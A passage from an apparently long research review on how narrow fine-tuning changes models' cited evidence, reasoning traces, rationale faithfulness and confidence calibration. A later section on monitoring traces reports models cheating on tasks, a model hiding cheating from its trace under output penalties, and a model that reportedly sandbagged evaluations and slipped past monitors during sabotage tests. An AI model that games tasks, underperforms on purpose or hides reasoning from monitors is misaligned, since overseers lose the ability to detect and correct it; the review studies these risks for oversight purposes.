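| Qwen3.5-9B, rejection sampling | 79.7% | 0.556 | 70.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.6% | 0.625 | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1% | 0.594 | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 74.7% | 0.493 | 59.7% |

GPT-5.2 had the most accurate verdicts of the four systems without task training, but it copied evidence least exactly and tied for the lowest F1. Gemma-4-31B had the best evidence but only middling verdicts. Across all six systems, the correlation between verdict accuracy and evidence F1 was 0.12. Six systems are too few to give a reliable correlation, but the reversals in rank show that choosing a model for its accuracy can mean getting worse evidence.

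This is consistent with the improvement within Qwen3.5-9B, because accuracy and evidence can improve together when a developer trains one model and still be only weakly related across models with different training histories.

Other experiments show more directly that citation quality and answer correctness can change independently. *SelfCite* (2025) took a model's finished answers and replaced only the citations, choosing the best of several candidates. Citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) varied how much text models with 8 to 120 billion parameters had to cite at once. Citation quality was usually highest for whole paragraphs. Switching from single sentences to the best setting raised citation quality by a median of 40% but barely changed answer correctness. The contract prompt asks for a sentence or list item, so its evidence scores may partly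 reflect that choice of unit.

A combined score can make a system seem much better at judging claims when most of the gain comes from better evidence. FEVEROUS is a fact-checking benchmark whose strict score gives credit only when both the answer and the submitted evidence are good enough. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026), replacing one source of evidence with another raised the strict score by 9.61 points but answer accuracy by only 1.96. To locate the gain, the study paired each set of answers with each set of evidence. New evidence with the old answers added 7.92 points, and new answers with the old evidence added 0.53. The rest appeared only when both changed, because some cases needed both the new answer and the new evidence to earn credit.

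Even perfect agreement with human-marked passages would not show that those passages led the model to its answer. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered whether two film directors shared a nationality and cited the two documents that annotators had marked. The researchers removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. Removing one of the cited documents made little difference, but removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the citations. This is a single example, and removing a document also changes the prompt in other ways. Still, the contract scores likewise measure whether the clause is real and relevant, which is enough for checking the verdict, but not whether the model relied on it.

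### Where researchers have found losses

Most research on citation and fine-tuning aims to improve citation. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) finds that supervised fine-tuning is the most common kind of training in the field and is used mainly to improve attribution. In *AutoSupervision* (2026), task-specific fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-9B's score for locating evidence in scientific manuscripts from 0.451 to 0.643. Such studies don't isolate the effect of leaving evidence out of the training targets. Few studies have tested whether answer-only supervised fine-tuning makes requested text quotations worse, and none found so far shows that it does.

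The clearest loss after answer-only fine-tuning involves evidence in images. In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, on 7,765 questions and answers about medical scans. They then asked it to mark organs and abnormalities by giving the coordinates of a box. Such boxes show a clinician which part of the scan the model reports using. The tuned model replied with phrases such as "Left Lung" and gave no usable box for any of the 418 requests. A second training run had the same result. A test of answers alone would have missed this loss, because accuracy on yes-or-no and other questions with one-word answers from SLAKE, one of the two training datasets, rose from 64.6% to 77.1%.

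This is a complete loss of requested reporting, but the lost boxes had been hardly better than a fixed guess. The researchers measured each box by its overlap with the correct box, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. The original model averaged 0.11, and always drawing a box in the centre of the image gave 0.10. When the researchers trained another copy on the same answers plus requests paired with shuffled boxes, it produced a box every time, but the average overlap was only 0.02. A developer who checked only whether boxes appeared would have thought the problem was solved. This copy can't show whether answer-only training had erased any ability to locate organs, because training on shuffled boxes teaches a model to put boxes in the wrong places. Training with correct boxes did much better and is one of the remedies for this kind of loss.

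Several differences might explain why the contract model kept citing evidence and the image model did not. The contract model's targets used the same wrapper as the longer prompt, so it only had to fill in more fields to cite evidence, while the image model had to switch from words to coordinates. Training the contract model updated a small adapter and used each example once, while training the image model updated all its parameters and used each example three times. The contract model was also already good at quoting before training, with a precision of 0.830. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matter.

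The other loss involves text citations, but the training was reinforcement learning. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) built a system that searches medical sources, writes a summary with numbered citations and then answers a question. They first trained it on examples whose citations had passed an automatic check for support, and then rewarded it for correct answers only. Averaged over three training runs, the second stage raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but it also raised the share of claims that were uncited or not supported by their citation from 16.5% to 31.8%. It partly undid the earlier citation training, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since the same base model with ordinary document retrieval and neither kind of training had a rate of 17.7%.

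The system kept citing evidence because the prompt required it, but its citations became less accurate. It seems to have relied more on what it had already learned. When the researchers replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant text, its accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 17 for a version also rewarded for supported claims. A combined reliability score would have hidden the problem, because it rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5 while its factual support component fell from 3.25 to 2.82.

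Rewarding only the answer can also fail to teach a model which passages to use. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, analysed models that first select passages from a long document and then answer. Suppose the model selects a needed passage with probability p. They show that the training signal for selecting it is at most

p(1 − p) · δ · q

where δ is the most that the passage can add to the expected reward, and q is the probability that the model has already selected the other passages that make it useful. If an answer needs four passages and the model selects each independently with probability 0.2, then q is 0.2³ = 0.008. With δ = 1, the signal is at most 0.16 × 0.008, or about 0.0013. A direct reward of 1 for selecting the passage would add 0.16, which is 125 times as much. In their training runs, the share of needed passages that the model selected soon stopped rising when the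 reward depended only on the answer. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that progress under an answer-only reward levelled off early, and that a reward for identifying evidence made the selected passages more complete.

Contract verdicts are an easier case because one clause is often enough to settle them. When it is, q is close to 1, and a signal from the verdict alone could still favour reading the right clause. The formula describes reinforcement learning with an explicit selection step, so it applies to supervised fine-tuning only by analogy. The medical system wrote citations throughout training, and its reward did not depend on whether they supported its claims, so it could drift towards careless citations. The contract model wrote no quotations during answer-only fine-tuning, and it usually had to read the contract to get the verdict right, since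 its general knowledge did not include what two particular companies had agreed.

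## Reasoning traces and rationales after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a reasoning model on targets without reasoning traces can make it stop producing them, and the explanations it still writes may become less faithful. Researchers have measured the loss of traces in some detail, but the evidence on faithfulness is older and more limited.

### Measuring the disappearance of traces

Twist and colleagues call this disappearance *reasoning-trace collapse*. They fine-tuned four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-7B, Llama-R1-8B and Olmo-3-7B), each on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each target included an explanation before the answer, so the models were still trained to write a rationale. This makes the test milder than answer-only fine-tuning.

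The researchers trained each model twice, with different random seeds, and tested it every 100 steps up to step 2,000. Each test used 256 new chemistry questions, 256 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 256 programming tasks from EvalPlus. The prompts did not ask for a trace, so the results describe default reporting. A program sorted the replies into four groups:

- *Valid*: the trace is complete, has some text in it and is clearly separate from the answer.
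- *Empty*: the trace markers are there, with nothing between them.
- *Missing*: the program finds no trace.
- *Truncated*: the trace starts but never closes, so no separate answer follows.

The program checks only structure, so a valid trace can still be wrong or unfaithful.

Overall accuracy can't show whether a model reasons badly or has stopped reasoning. Twist and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy conditional on a valid trace:

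conditional accuracy = (correct replies with a valid trace)/(all replies with a valid trace)

If 60 of 100 replies have a valid trace and 59 of those are correct, the conditional accuracy is 98%, regardless of how many of the other 40 are correct. When the share of valid traces falls but conditional accuracy stays high, the model still usually answers correctly when it reasons, but it reasons less often.

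### Better answers with no traces

On chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B ended with 0% valid traces, while their accuracy rose to 50–57%, from 28.9% for Qwen3-8B and 34.0% for Nemotron-7B. In both Qwen3-8B runs with the model's default format, the share of valid traces fell early, to about 10% by step 400 and zero by step 700.

Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from the loss of reasoning traces. Before training, 27% of Qwen3-8B's chemistry replies were truncated, leaving no usable answer. The model was right in 39.6% of its replies with a valid trace. If it had finished the truncated replies and been right equally often, its accuracy would have been about 11 points higher. So perhaps 11 of the 25 points it gained came from always reaching an answer. The true figure is probably lower, because the questions it failed to finish were likely harder.

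The loss of valid traces also extended to school mathematics, which the training data did not cover. After training in its default format, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace for 60% of GSM8K problems, down from 98%. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 80%, while its conditional accuracy went from 97% to 98%. Twist and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had become less likely to reason, but not necessarily worse at it.

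Among the other 40% of replies, skipping a trace harmed accuracy much less than failing to finish one. About 22% of replies had an empty trace and 18% had a truncated one. Replies with a valid trace accounted for about 59 points of the 80% accuracy, so these two groups together accounted for about 20. Truncated replies probably contributed none of those points, because in Olmo-3-7B's GSM8K results, where every invalid trace was truncated, all the correct answers came from replies with valid traces. If the same is true of Qwen3-8B, it was right in about 93% of its replies with an empty trace, and almost all of the fall in accuracy came from truncated traces. An operator who monitored only accuracy would see a sign of the truncated traces but hardly any sign of the empty ones.

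For Qwen3-8B, the evidence points to suppression. The tuned model still wrote valid traces for 92% of programming tasks. GPT-5-mini also checked 100 of Qwen3-8B's valid GSM8K traces from before training and 100 from after, and judged 94% of the earlier traces and 92% of the later ones correct. This small audit of one model gives no sign that the remaining traces got much worse.

The results for Llama-R1-8B are less reassuring. In one training format, it still wrote a valid trace for every GSM8K problem, but its conditional accuracy fell from 89.2% to 70.1%. Checking only whether traces were present would have missed this drop.

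The collapse also occurred in other settings. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, lost its chemistry traces too. Lower learning rates generally delayed the loss but also weakened the improvement in chemistry. When the researchers tuned Qwen3-8B on mathematics or programming instead, the loss was often greatest in the subject the model was trained on, where the prompts most resemble the training prompts. These extra experiments used one run each.

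### Training on data that has no traces

A developer whose data contains no traces must still decide how to format the examples, because a reasoning model expects a place for the trace. Twist and colleagues compared five options:

- *No block*: the target begins with the explanation and contains no trace markers.
- *Empty block*: the target begins with an opening and a closing marker with nothing between them.
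- *Masked block*: the target has the same empty block, but the training loss skips it.
- *Response-only loss*: the target has the same empty block, and the loss skips both the block and the question.
- *Teacher traces*: GPT-5-mini writes a trace for each training question, and the model learns to produce it before the explanation and answer.

The table gives the results on chemistry. Each cell holds the percentage of valid traces, followed by the percentage of correct answers.

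| Training | Qwen3-8B | Nemotron-7B | Llama-R1-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 73.0 / 28.9 | 73.0 / 34.0 | 57.4 / 32.4 | 83.6 / 23.8 |
| No block | 0.0 / 52.3 | 0.0 / 53.5 | 0.2 / 54.5 | 59.2 / 19.9 |
| Empty block | 0.0 / 54.1 | 0.0 / 51.4 | 70.9 / 43.2 | 61.5 / 22.9 |
| Masked block | 81.4 / 42.8 | 75.4 / 44.3 | 61.7 / 41.8 | 61.9 / 20.7 |
| Response-only loss | 83.0 / 45.1 | 82.0 / 50.0 | 53.7 / 38.9 | 71.3 / 31.8 |
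| Teacher traces | 99.2 / 50.8 | 97.9 / 44.7 | 98.2 / 55.3 | 23.6 / 10.9 |

On GSM8K, the percentages of valid traces were as follows.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Nemotron-7B | Llama-R1-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 98.4 | 100.0 | 93.8 | 99.6 |
| No block | 96.3 | 99.4 | 58.6 | 44.9 |
| Empty block | 60.2 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 79.7 |
| Masked block | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.3 |
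| Response-only loss | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 52.5 |
| Teacher traces | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 21.9 |

Training on an empty reasoning block teaches the model to close a trace as soon as it opens one, while leaving the block out teaches it to start with the explanation. It is hard to predict which will do more damage. On GSM8K, the empty block was much worse than no block for Qwen3-8B but much better for Llama-R1-8B and Olmo-3-7B. Nemotron-7B kept its traces with either format.

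For examples without a trace, Qwen3-8B's default format includes an empty block, while the other three models' defaults leave the block out. For every model in which the choice mattered on GSM8K, the default reduced performance more than the alternative did.

#### What masking costs

With the empty block masked, the model is no longer directly trained to write an empty trace, but it still learns to give good answers after one. With either kind of masking, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B wrote valid chemistry traces at least as often as before fine-tuning.

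But the versions trained without the empty block in the loss also scored lower on chemistry, and may have learned less of it. Qwen3-8B's accuracy reached 42.8% with the masked block and 45.1% with response-only loss, compared with 54.1% when the loss included the empty block. Truncated traces account for part of the gap, because 16–18% of the masked versions' replies never reached an answer. A developer choosing on accuracy alone would pick the version trained with the empty block in the loss, which never writes a trace.

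Masking the empty block was not always better than leaving it in the loss. Llama-R1-8B had more valid chemistry traces without masking. The difference was clearer for Olmo-3-7B on GSM8K, where 79.7% of traces were valid with the plain empty block and 52.5% with response-only loss. Much of the benefit for Llama-R1-8B therefore seems to come from including the empty block in the training text, whether or not it is masked.

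#### Traces from a teacher

With teacher traces, three of the models produced a valid trace for nearly every chemistry question. However, the teacher, GPT-5-mini, was given the correct response before it wrote each trace and was told to summarize briefly how to reach it. Training on these after-the-fact traces may teach a model to write tidy accounts that have little influence on its answers. The experiment did not test whether the models' traces were faithful. The teacher also failed to provide a usable trace for about 10% of the questions, and the researchers left those examples without one.

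Teacher traces harmed Olmo-3-7B more than any other option. Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 96.5% to 21.1% because 78% of its replies contained a trace that never closed. In the run that Twist and colleagues examined, the model ended its turn in the middle of these traces, before reaching the length limit.

They suggest, but have not tested, that the cause may be an interaction between Olmo-3-7B's earlier reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The model's prompt template may also contribute, since it writes the opening trace marker automatically. A model trained without a block might then write its usual explanation and answer inside the open trace and stop. This could explain why 55% of GSM8K replies were truncated after training with no block, but it doesn't explain the failure with teacher traces, which included closing markers.

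A model can also act as its own teacher. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use two copies of the same model. One copy receives the question and an example response, with an instruction to answer in its own words and include its thinking. The other receives only the question and writes a reply. Training moves the second copy's token probabilities towards those of the first. Data without reasoning traces can therefore still produce a training signal for reasoning in the model's own style.

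On a test of choosing the right software tool, showing the model an example response raised its success rate from 42% to 100%. The researchers read 50 of the resulting explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them. The model shown examples, which acts as the teacher, also stayed closer to the original model than an ordinary fine-tuned version did, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. But like GPT-5-mini, the teacher had seen the answer, so its explanations could be just as post hoc.

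### Switching the trace back on

Many reasoning models have a setting that turns the trace on or off, so an operator might expect turning it on to restore a lost trace. Twist and colleagues did not test this. The closest evidence comes from *GRADE* (2026), a study of models that assess AI tutors' replies.

The study's fine-tuned model scored 0.72 on one part of the assessment with thinking mode off and 0.22 with it on. With thinking on, the model left its reasoning trace empty, then wrote solutions to mathematics problems instead of labels. It had 1,024 tokens available for thinking, so a lack of space did not cause the problem. Thinking mode was not harmful by itself either, since only about 1–2% of replies were unusable when the researchers turned it on without fine-tuning.

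After training on an enlarged dataset, performance with thinking on recovered to 0.72 and every reply was usable. This makes it more plausible that the earlier fine-tuning suppressed the reasoning skill than that it erased it, although additional training can also teach a skill afresh. More practically for an operator, turning on the trace can fail to restore any reasoning and can also ruin the answers.

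### Testing whether an explanation affects the answer

A trace or rationale can be complete and sensible without having influenced the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues proposed several tests that change the explanation and then check whether the answer changes too. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ley, Tanneru and colleagues, 2024) illustrates one of them with the question of what 5! equals. The model explains its answer in three steps: it writes 5! as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, works out that the product is 120, and concludes that the answer is 120. This example works for all three tests below.

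- *Early termination* cuts the explanation short and asks for the answer. If the model already says 120 after the first step, it did not need the other two.
- *Filler substitution* replaces the later steps with "(...)". If the model still says 120, the content of those steps made no difference.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords the steps, for instance as "multiply the whole numbers from one to five". If the answer changes, the model was relying on particular words and not on the argument.

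Early termination also gives each explanation a score. If the explanation has N steps and the model first gives its final answer after step i, the score is i/N, the fraction of the explanation that counts as faithful. If the model first answers 120 after the second of the three steps, the explanation scores 2/3.

Researchers can measure how often a model's answer matches its original answer across a dataset after they change its reasoning. A high match rate suggests unfaithful explanations if they cut the reasoning short or replaced it with filler, but faithful ones if they paraphrased it, because rewording should not affect a sound argument.

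### An early study of fine-tuning and faithfulness

*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) applied these tests to Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These older models don't write a separate reasoning trace. The prompt asked for numbered steps before the answer, so the study measured the faithfulness of requested rationales.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of each model on medical exam questions, everyday reasoning questions or GSM8K. The training targets for the medical and everyday questions contained only answers. On GSM8K, training on answers alone did not improve accuracy, so the researchers used targets with reasoning steps.

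Fine-tuning on answers alone made Llama-3-8B's rationales less faithful. After training on MedQA (medical questions) or CosmosQA (everyday reasoning), the model more often kept the same answer when the researchers cut its reasoning short or replaced it with filler. Both of these results held for LoRA adapters of rank 8, 16 and 32. The model also changed its answer more often, on average, when the researchers reworded its reasoning. The copy trained on GSM8K with reasoning steps remained more faithful, but its training data also covered a different subject, so the steps may not be the reason.

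Fine-tuning barely changed the results for GPT-4, and it changed those for GPT-3.5 similarly little. Lobo and colleagues suggest that larger models need smaller weight changes to learn a new task. GPT-4's reasoning was also less faithful even before fine-tuning. It usually gave the same answer with most of its reasoning steps removed, so these tests could detect little further decline.

Rationales can deteriorate badly after fine-tuning. In one published example, the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, asked to diagnose a contact lens wearer with a painful eye and blurred vision, repeated in step after step that the patient had pain or blurry vision and that this was serious. Cutting this rationale short would hardly affect the answer, because the later steps add nothing. The lower faithfulness scores may therefore partly reflect worse rationales, and not only a weaker link between rationale and answer.

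The original model's rationale for the same patient was far more readable but hardly trustworthy either. It described a telltale ulcer in a photograph the model could not see. It also supported one kind of herpes infection, while the model's final answer was a different kind. Measuring a loss requires comparing the tuned model with the original, but the original may be a poor standard.

Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning also fell in many cases after fine-tuning. On GSM8K it fell for all three models, and Llama-3-8B generally had the largest drops. An operator who asks a fine-tuned model to reason step by step may therefore get a worse answer as well as a less faithful explanation.

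### What faithfulness tests cannot show

A model that gives the same answer without its explanation may have ignored the explanation, or may have used it without needing it. For example, a model that has memorized 5! will fail an early termination test even if it did multiply the numbers this time. This is a particular problem after answer-only fine-tuning, which trains a model to answer without writing any steps. Faithfulness scores could fall simply because the questions have become easier for the model.

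If the answer does change, the explanation affected it but may still be a bad account of how the model got there. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using artificial arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. They trained small models from scratch on valid traces. On the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had faultless grammar and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the error.

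They also trained a model on traces in which they had shuffled a tenth of the words and symbols. It solved 60% of the hardest problems, about as many as the model trained on clean traces (58%), although none of its own traces was valid. A model trained on traces from unrelated problems solved only 17%, barely better than always answering zero. The shuffled traces, though invalid, evidently contained something the model could use. An early-termination test would probably count such traces as faithful, because removing them would change many answers.

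These models have 124 million parameters, far fewer than a typical reasoning model, and their training differs from fine-tuning. The experiments show that a trace can be useful without being valid, but not how often this happens in practice. Puduppully and colleagues also point out that a model that gives a correct answer with an invalid trace may still have reasoned soundly internally.

An explanation can pass all three faithfulness tests and still leave out something that affected the answer, such as a hint in the prompt. The tests also do not measure how much a model's rationales vary when it answers the same question several times.

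Training directly for faithfulness has not worked well so far. Ley and colleagues selected the explanations that scored best on early termination and fine-tuned models on them. The improvement was small and did not carry over reliably to other datasets.

### Why developers read traces

Developers use traces to look for misbehaviour as well as to check answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues for using a *monitor*, an automated system that reads a model's trace and flags signs of harmful intent. Models that cheat on a task have written things like "Let's hack" in their traces. Traces can also reveal a fault in a test, or show that a model has detected that it is being tested. Puduppully and colleagues recount that in 2026 the evaluation organisation METR used raw traces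 to study how a large group of AI agents had coordinated and recruited one another into risky experiments.

The argument for trusting traces depends partly on the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models. In a Transformer, information about each token passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it, so a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the written text. Korbak and colleagues call this the *necessity* of thinking out loud. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, which they call a *propensity*.

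Narrow fine-tuning tasks such as sorting a contract clause or answering a familiar chemistry question may take few dependent steps, so whether the model writes a trace probably depends on propensity rather than on need. Training on targets without traces weakens that propensity. Qwen3-8B could drop its chemistry traces and still become more accurate. If a task required a trace, dropping it would hurt the answers, and the operator would be more likely to notice.

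Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model can leave relevant reasoning out of its trace. An innocent-looking trace on an easy task is weak evidence that the model is safe. They recommend monitoring traces as one layer of protection among several, and they warn that changes in training or architecture could make monitoring less effective.

#### Training that changes traces indirectly

Developers can make reasoning traces less reliable without training on them directly. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that training on only a model's final output can make its trace hide bad behaviour. A model that learns to make its output look safe may learn to make its trace look safe too. A safe-looking trace can also make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. The research note *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* gives an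 example from reinforcement learning in simple artificial environments. When the researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated, it also stopped mentioning the cheating in its trace.

Only part of this applies to answer-only fine-tuning. Habits could still spread from the answer to the trace through the shared parameters. But the model writes no trace during supervised training on answers, so training can't reinforce traces that happened to precede good answers. Measuring the remaining effect would require experiments with supervised fine-tuning.

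*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning traces of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least the second such incident at the company. Redwood Research argues that the exposure significantly reduces confidence that the model's traces would reveal an intention to misbehave.

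#### How firm the reliance is now

A developer can depend more on traces even as they become less informative, as with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

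OpenAI nevertheless expanded its monitoring. It now checks for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users run Astra with tools, and it monitors all of the model's activity inside the company, including traces. It treats alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one.

OpenAI stresses that its findings about evasion come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. The company found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text. But monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to the system card as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as calling that decrease "substantial". OpenAI concludes that developers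 need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its reasoning trace.

A model's architecture could make its reasoning traces even less informative. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly. This could let a model carry out more steps before it has to write anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune they were worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

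These results concern large models and their developers' own training, and none of them measures the effect of narrow fine-tuning. A developer that protects traces in its own training can't control what happens to them after it releases a model's weights. OpenAI says in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it put no direct training pressure on the traces of these two open-weight models, so that other developers could build monitors for them. It also warns that the traces may contain invented content. An organisation that downloads one of these models can still tune it on targets without traces. If the model responds as Qwen3-8B did to chemistry, a monitor will have no traces to read on that task.

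## Stated and computed confidence after fine-tuning

Training on verdicts alone directly changes a model's computed confidence, because the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the recorded verdict. It affects stated confidence only indirectly. Written scores such as "9 out of 10" never appear in the targets, so nothing in the loss ties them to how often the model is right. The evidence on both kinds of confidence is mixed, partly because researchers use "calibration" for different measurements.

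### Three measures of confidence

Computed confidence is either a *probability score*, based on token probabilities, or an *agreement score*, based on the similarity between a model's repeated answers to the same question.

Suppose a model gives ten verdicts. The numbers are invented.

| Confidence | Number of verdicts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers:

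ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, use ten bins of equal width. In the example, the upper bin has an accuracy of 0.67 and the lower one 0.50, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.23 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.18. On average, confidence is 18 percentage points away from accuracy.

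The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each confidence f and the outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

A right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 4 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 2.70, which divided by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.27. Lower is better for both measures.

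Now suppose the model gives the same ten verdicts but states a confidence of 0.6 for each. Six of the ten are right, so ECE falls to zero, and the Brier score improves to 0.24. But a reviewer can't use these identical confidences to decide which verdicts to check. The original confidences were too high, but they ranked the verdicts in a somewhat useful order.

The *prediction-rejection ratio*, or PRR, measures only that order. The tester rejects answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and plots the average quality of the answers that remain. The area under this curve (AUC) is then compared with two others:

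PRR = (AUC of the confidence score − AUC of random order)/(AUC of perfect order − AUC of random order)

A PRR of 1 means the score rejects the worst answers first, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Halving every confidence would leave PRR unchanged but could make ECE much worse. PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as with translations.

### What the loss does to each kind

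Cross-entropy is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a model gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the true probability. Suppose that 70% of contracts with a certain kind of clause contradict a statement, and nothing else in the text helps to tell which ones. If the model gives "contradicts" a probability p, its expected loss is

−0.7 · ln p − 0.3 · ln(1 − p)

When a verdict is correct in 70% of similar cases, the expected cross-entropy loss is 0.61 if the model gives that verdict a probability of 0.7, 0.76 at 0.9 and 1.39 at 0.99. Overconfidence raises the loss because the other 30% of cases are penalized so heavily. Training on verdicts alone can therefore calibrate the probability of the verdict token, even if nobody intended it.

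This holds only while the model can't tell the training cases apart. If it trains on the same contracts repeatedly, it can memorise each one's recorded verdict and push that verdict's probability towards 1. That confidence is justified on the training set, where the model is now always right, but not on new contracts. A developer who decides when to stop training by accuracy alone may miss the overconfidence, because accuracy depends only on which verdict has the highest probability, not on how high that probability is.

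Fine-tuning does not correct the stated score in this way. The score can still change, since the same parameters produce it, but no training example penalises the model for writing "9" beside a wrong verdict. The score may also stay the same while accuracy changes. If the contract model had written 9 out of 10 every time, the ECE of its stated scores would have fallen from 0.153 to 0.004 as its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, although the scores carried no information about any particular contract. Its actual scores hardly varied, so a low ECE would also be weak evidence that they were informative.

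### Computed confidence in 216 combinations

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) is the broadest test of computed confidence after narrow fine-tuning. It trained six models, from the small BART Base and Flan-T5 Base to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-14B, on three tasks: English-to-Afrikaans translation, questions about a passage (SQuAD) and school mathematics (GSM8K). It compared 12 confidence measures before and after training, which gives 216 combinations of task, model and measure. Each result is an average over three training runs.

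PRR got worse in 112 combinations (43 significantly) and better in 104 (47 significantly). The study calls this a change in calibration, but PRR measures how well confidence ranks answers, so the counts don't show whether answers with a score of 0.9 were correct 90% of the time after fine-tuning. The study concludes that developers can't predict the direction of the change from the original model and must retest confidence measures after fine-tuning.

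#### A problem with the direction of the scores

The nearly even split is weaker evidence of unpredictability than it looks, because the 12 measures don't all move in the same direction. Some, such as average token probability, rise when the model is more certain, while others, such as average token entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens), rise when it is less certain. An appendix to *Confident in a Confidence Score* gives this as the reason paired measures have mirrored values in its main results.

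The counts seem to include those mirrored values. Going by the published signs, token probability improved in 13 of the 18 pairs of task and model and worsened in 5, while entropy improved in 5 and worsened in 13. The two measures moved in opposite directions in every pair, so reversing the sign of entropy makes them agree in all 18. Two measures that always move in opposite directions add as many improvements as losses to the total, whatever fine-tuning did.

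The results for token probability alone are more encouraging. On translation and SQuAD, it ranked answers better after training in 11 of 12 pairs. Its other four losses were in mathematics, where the comparison may mean little. For each model, the published PRR before training is either 0 or 0.5 in size for every measure, with no variation between runs. That pattern would arise if the untrained models got every mathematics question wrong, which leaves nothing to rank. The sizes of the changes are less certain, because the study's tables are inconsistent. For BART on SQuAD, one table gives an increase of 0.626, while another gives a PRR of 0.064 before training and 0.345 after, an increase of 0.281.

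Before fine-tuning, some of these models continued the text instead of doing the task, so their confidence may have had little to do with answer quality. The study therefore also used the model after one pass through the training data (an *epoch*) as a baseline. Against this baseline, PRR got worse in 110 of 216 combinations, but only two of those losses were statistically significant. This suggests that most of the reliable change happens as a model first learns the task.

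PRR fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next. For Qwen2.5-14B on translation, a different confidence measure ranked answers best in later epochs than in the first ones. The amount of training data made a significant difference in 31 combinations, or 13 when the number of training steps was held constant. An organisation that picks a confidence measure and a threshold for human review at one checkpoint would have to check both again at the next.

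#### Why probability scores drifted upwards

Confidence scores can rank answers better and still be too high. *Confident in a Confidence Score* compared confidence and quality on each test question after the first epoch and at the end of training. It called a change *relative overconfidence* if confidence rose while quality fell, and *relative underconfidence* if confidence fell while quality rose.

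When confidence was measured by token probability, five of the six models tended towards relative overconfidence. The clearest case was Llama 3.1-8B on SQuAD, where 51% of answers became relatively overconfident and 12% relatively underconfident. In an example from another dataset, a model was asked whether lightning ever strikes twice in the same place. Before training, it gave the right answer with a confidence of 0.39, and afterwards it gave the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.70. The exception was Flan-T5, which moved towards underconfidence on 80% of its translation answers.

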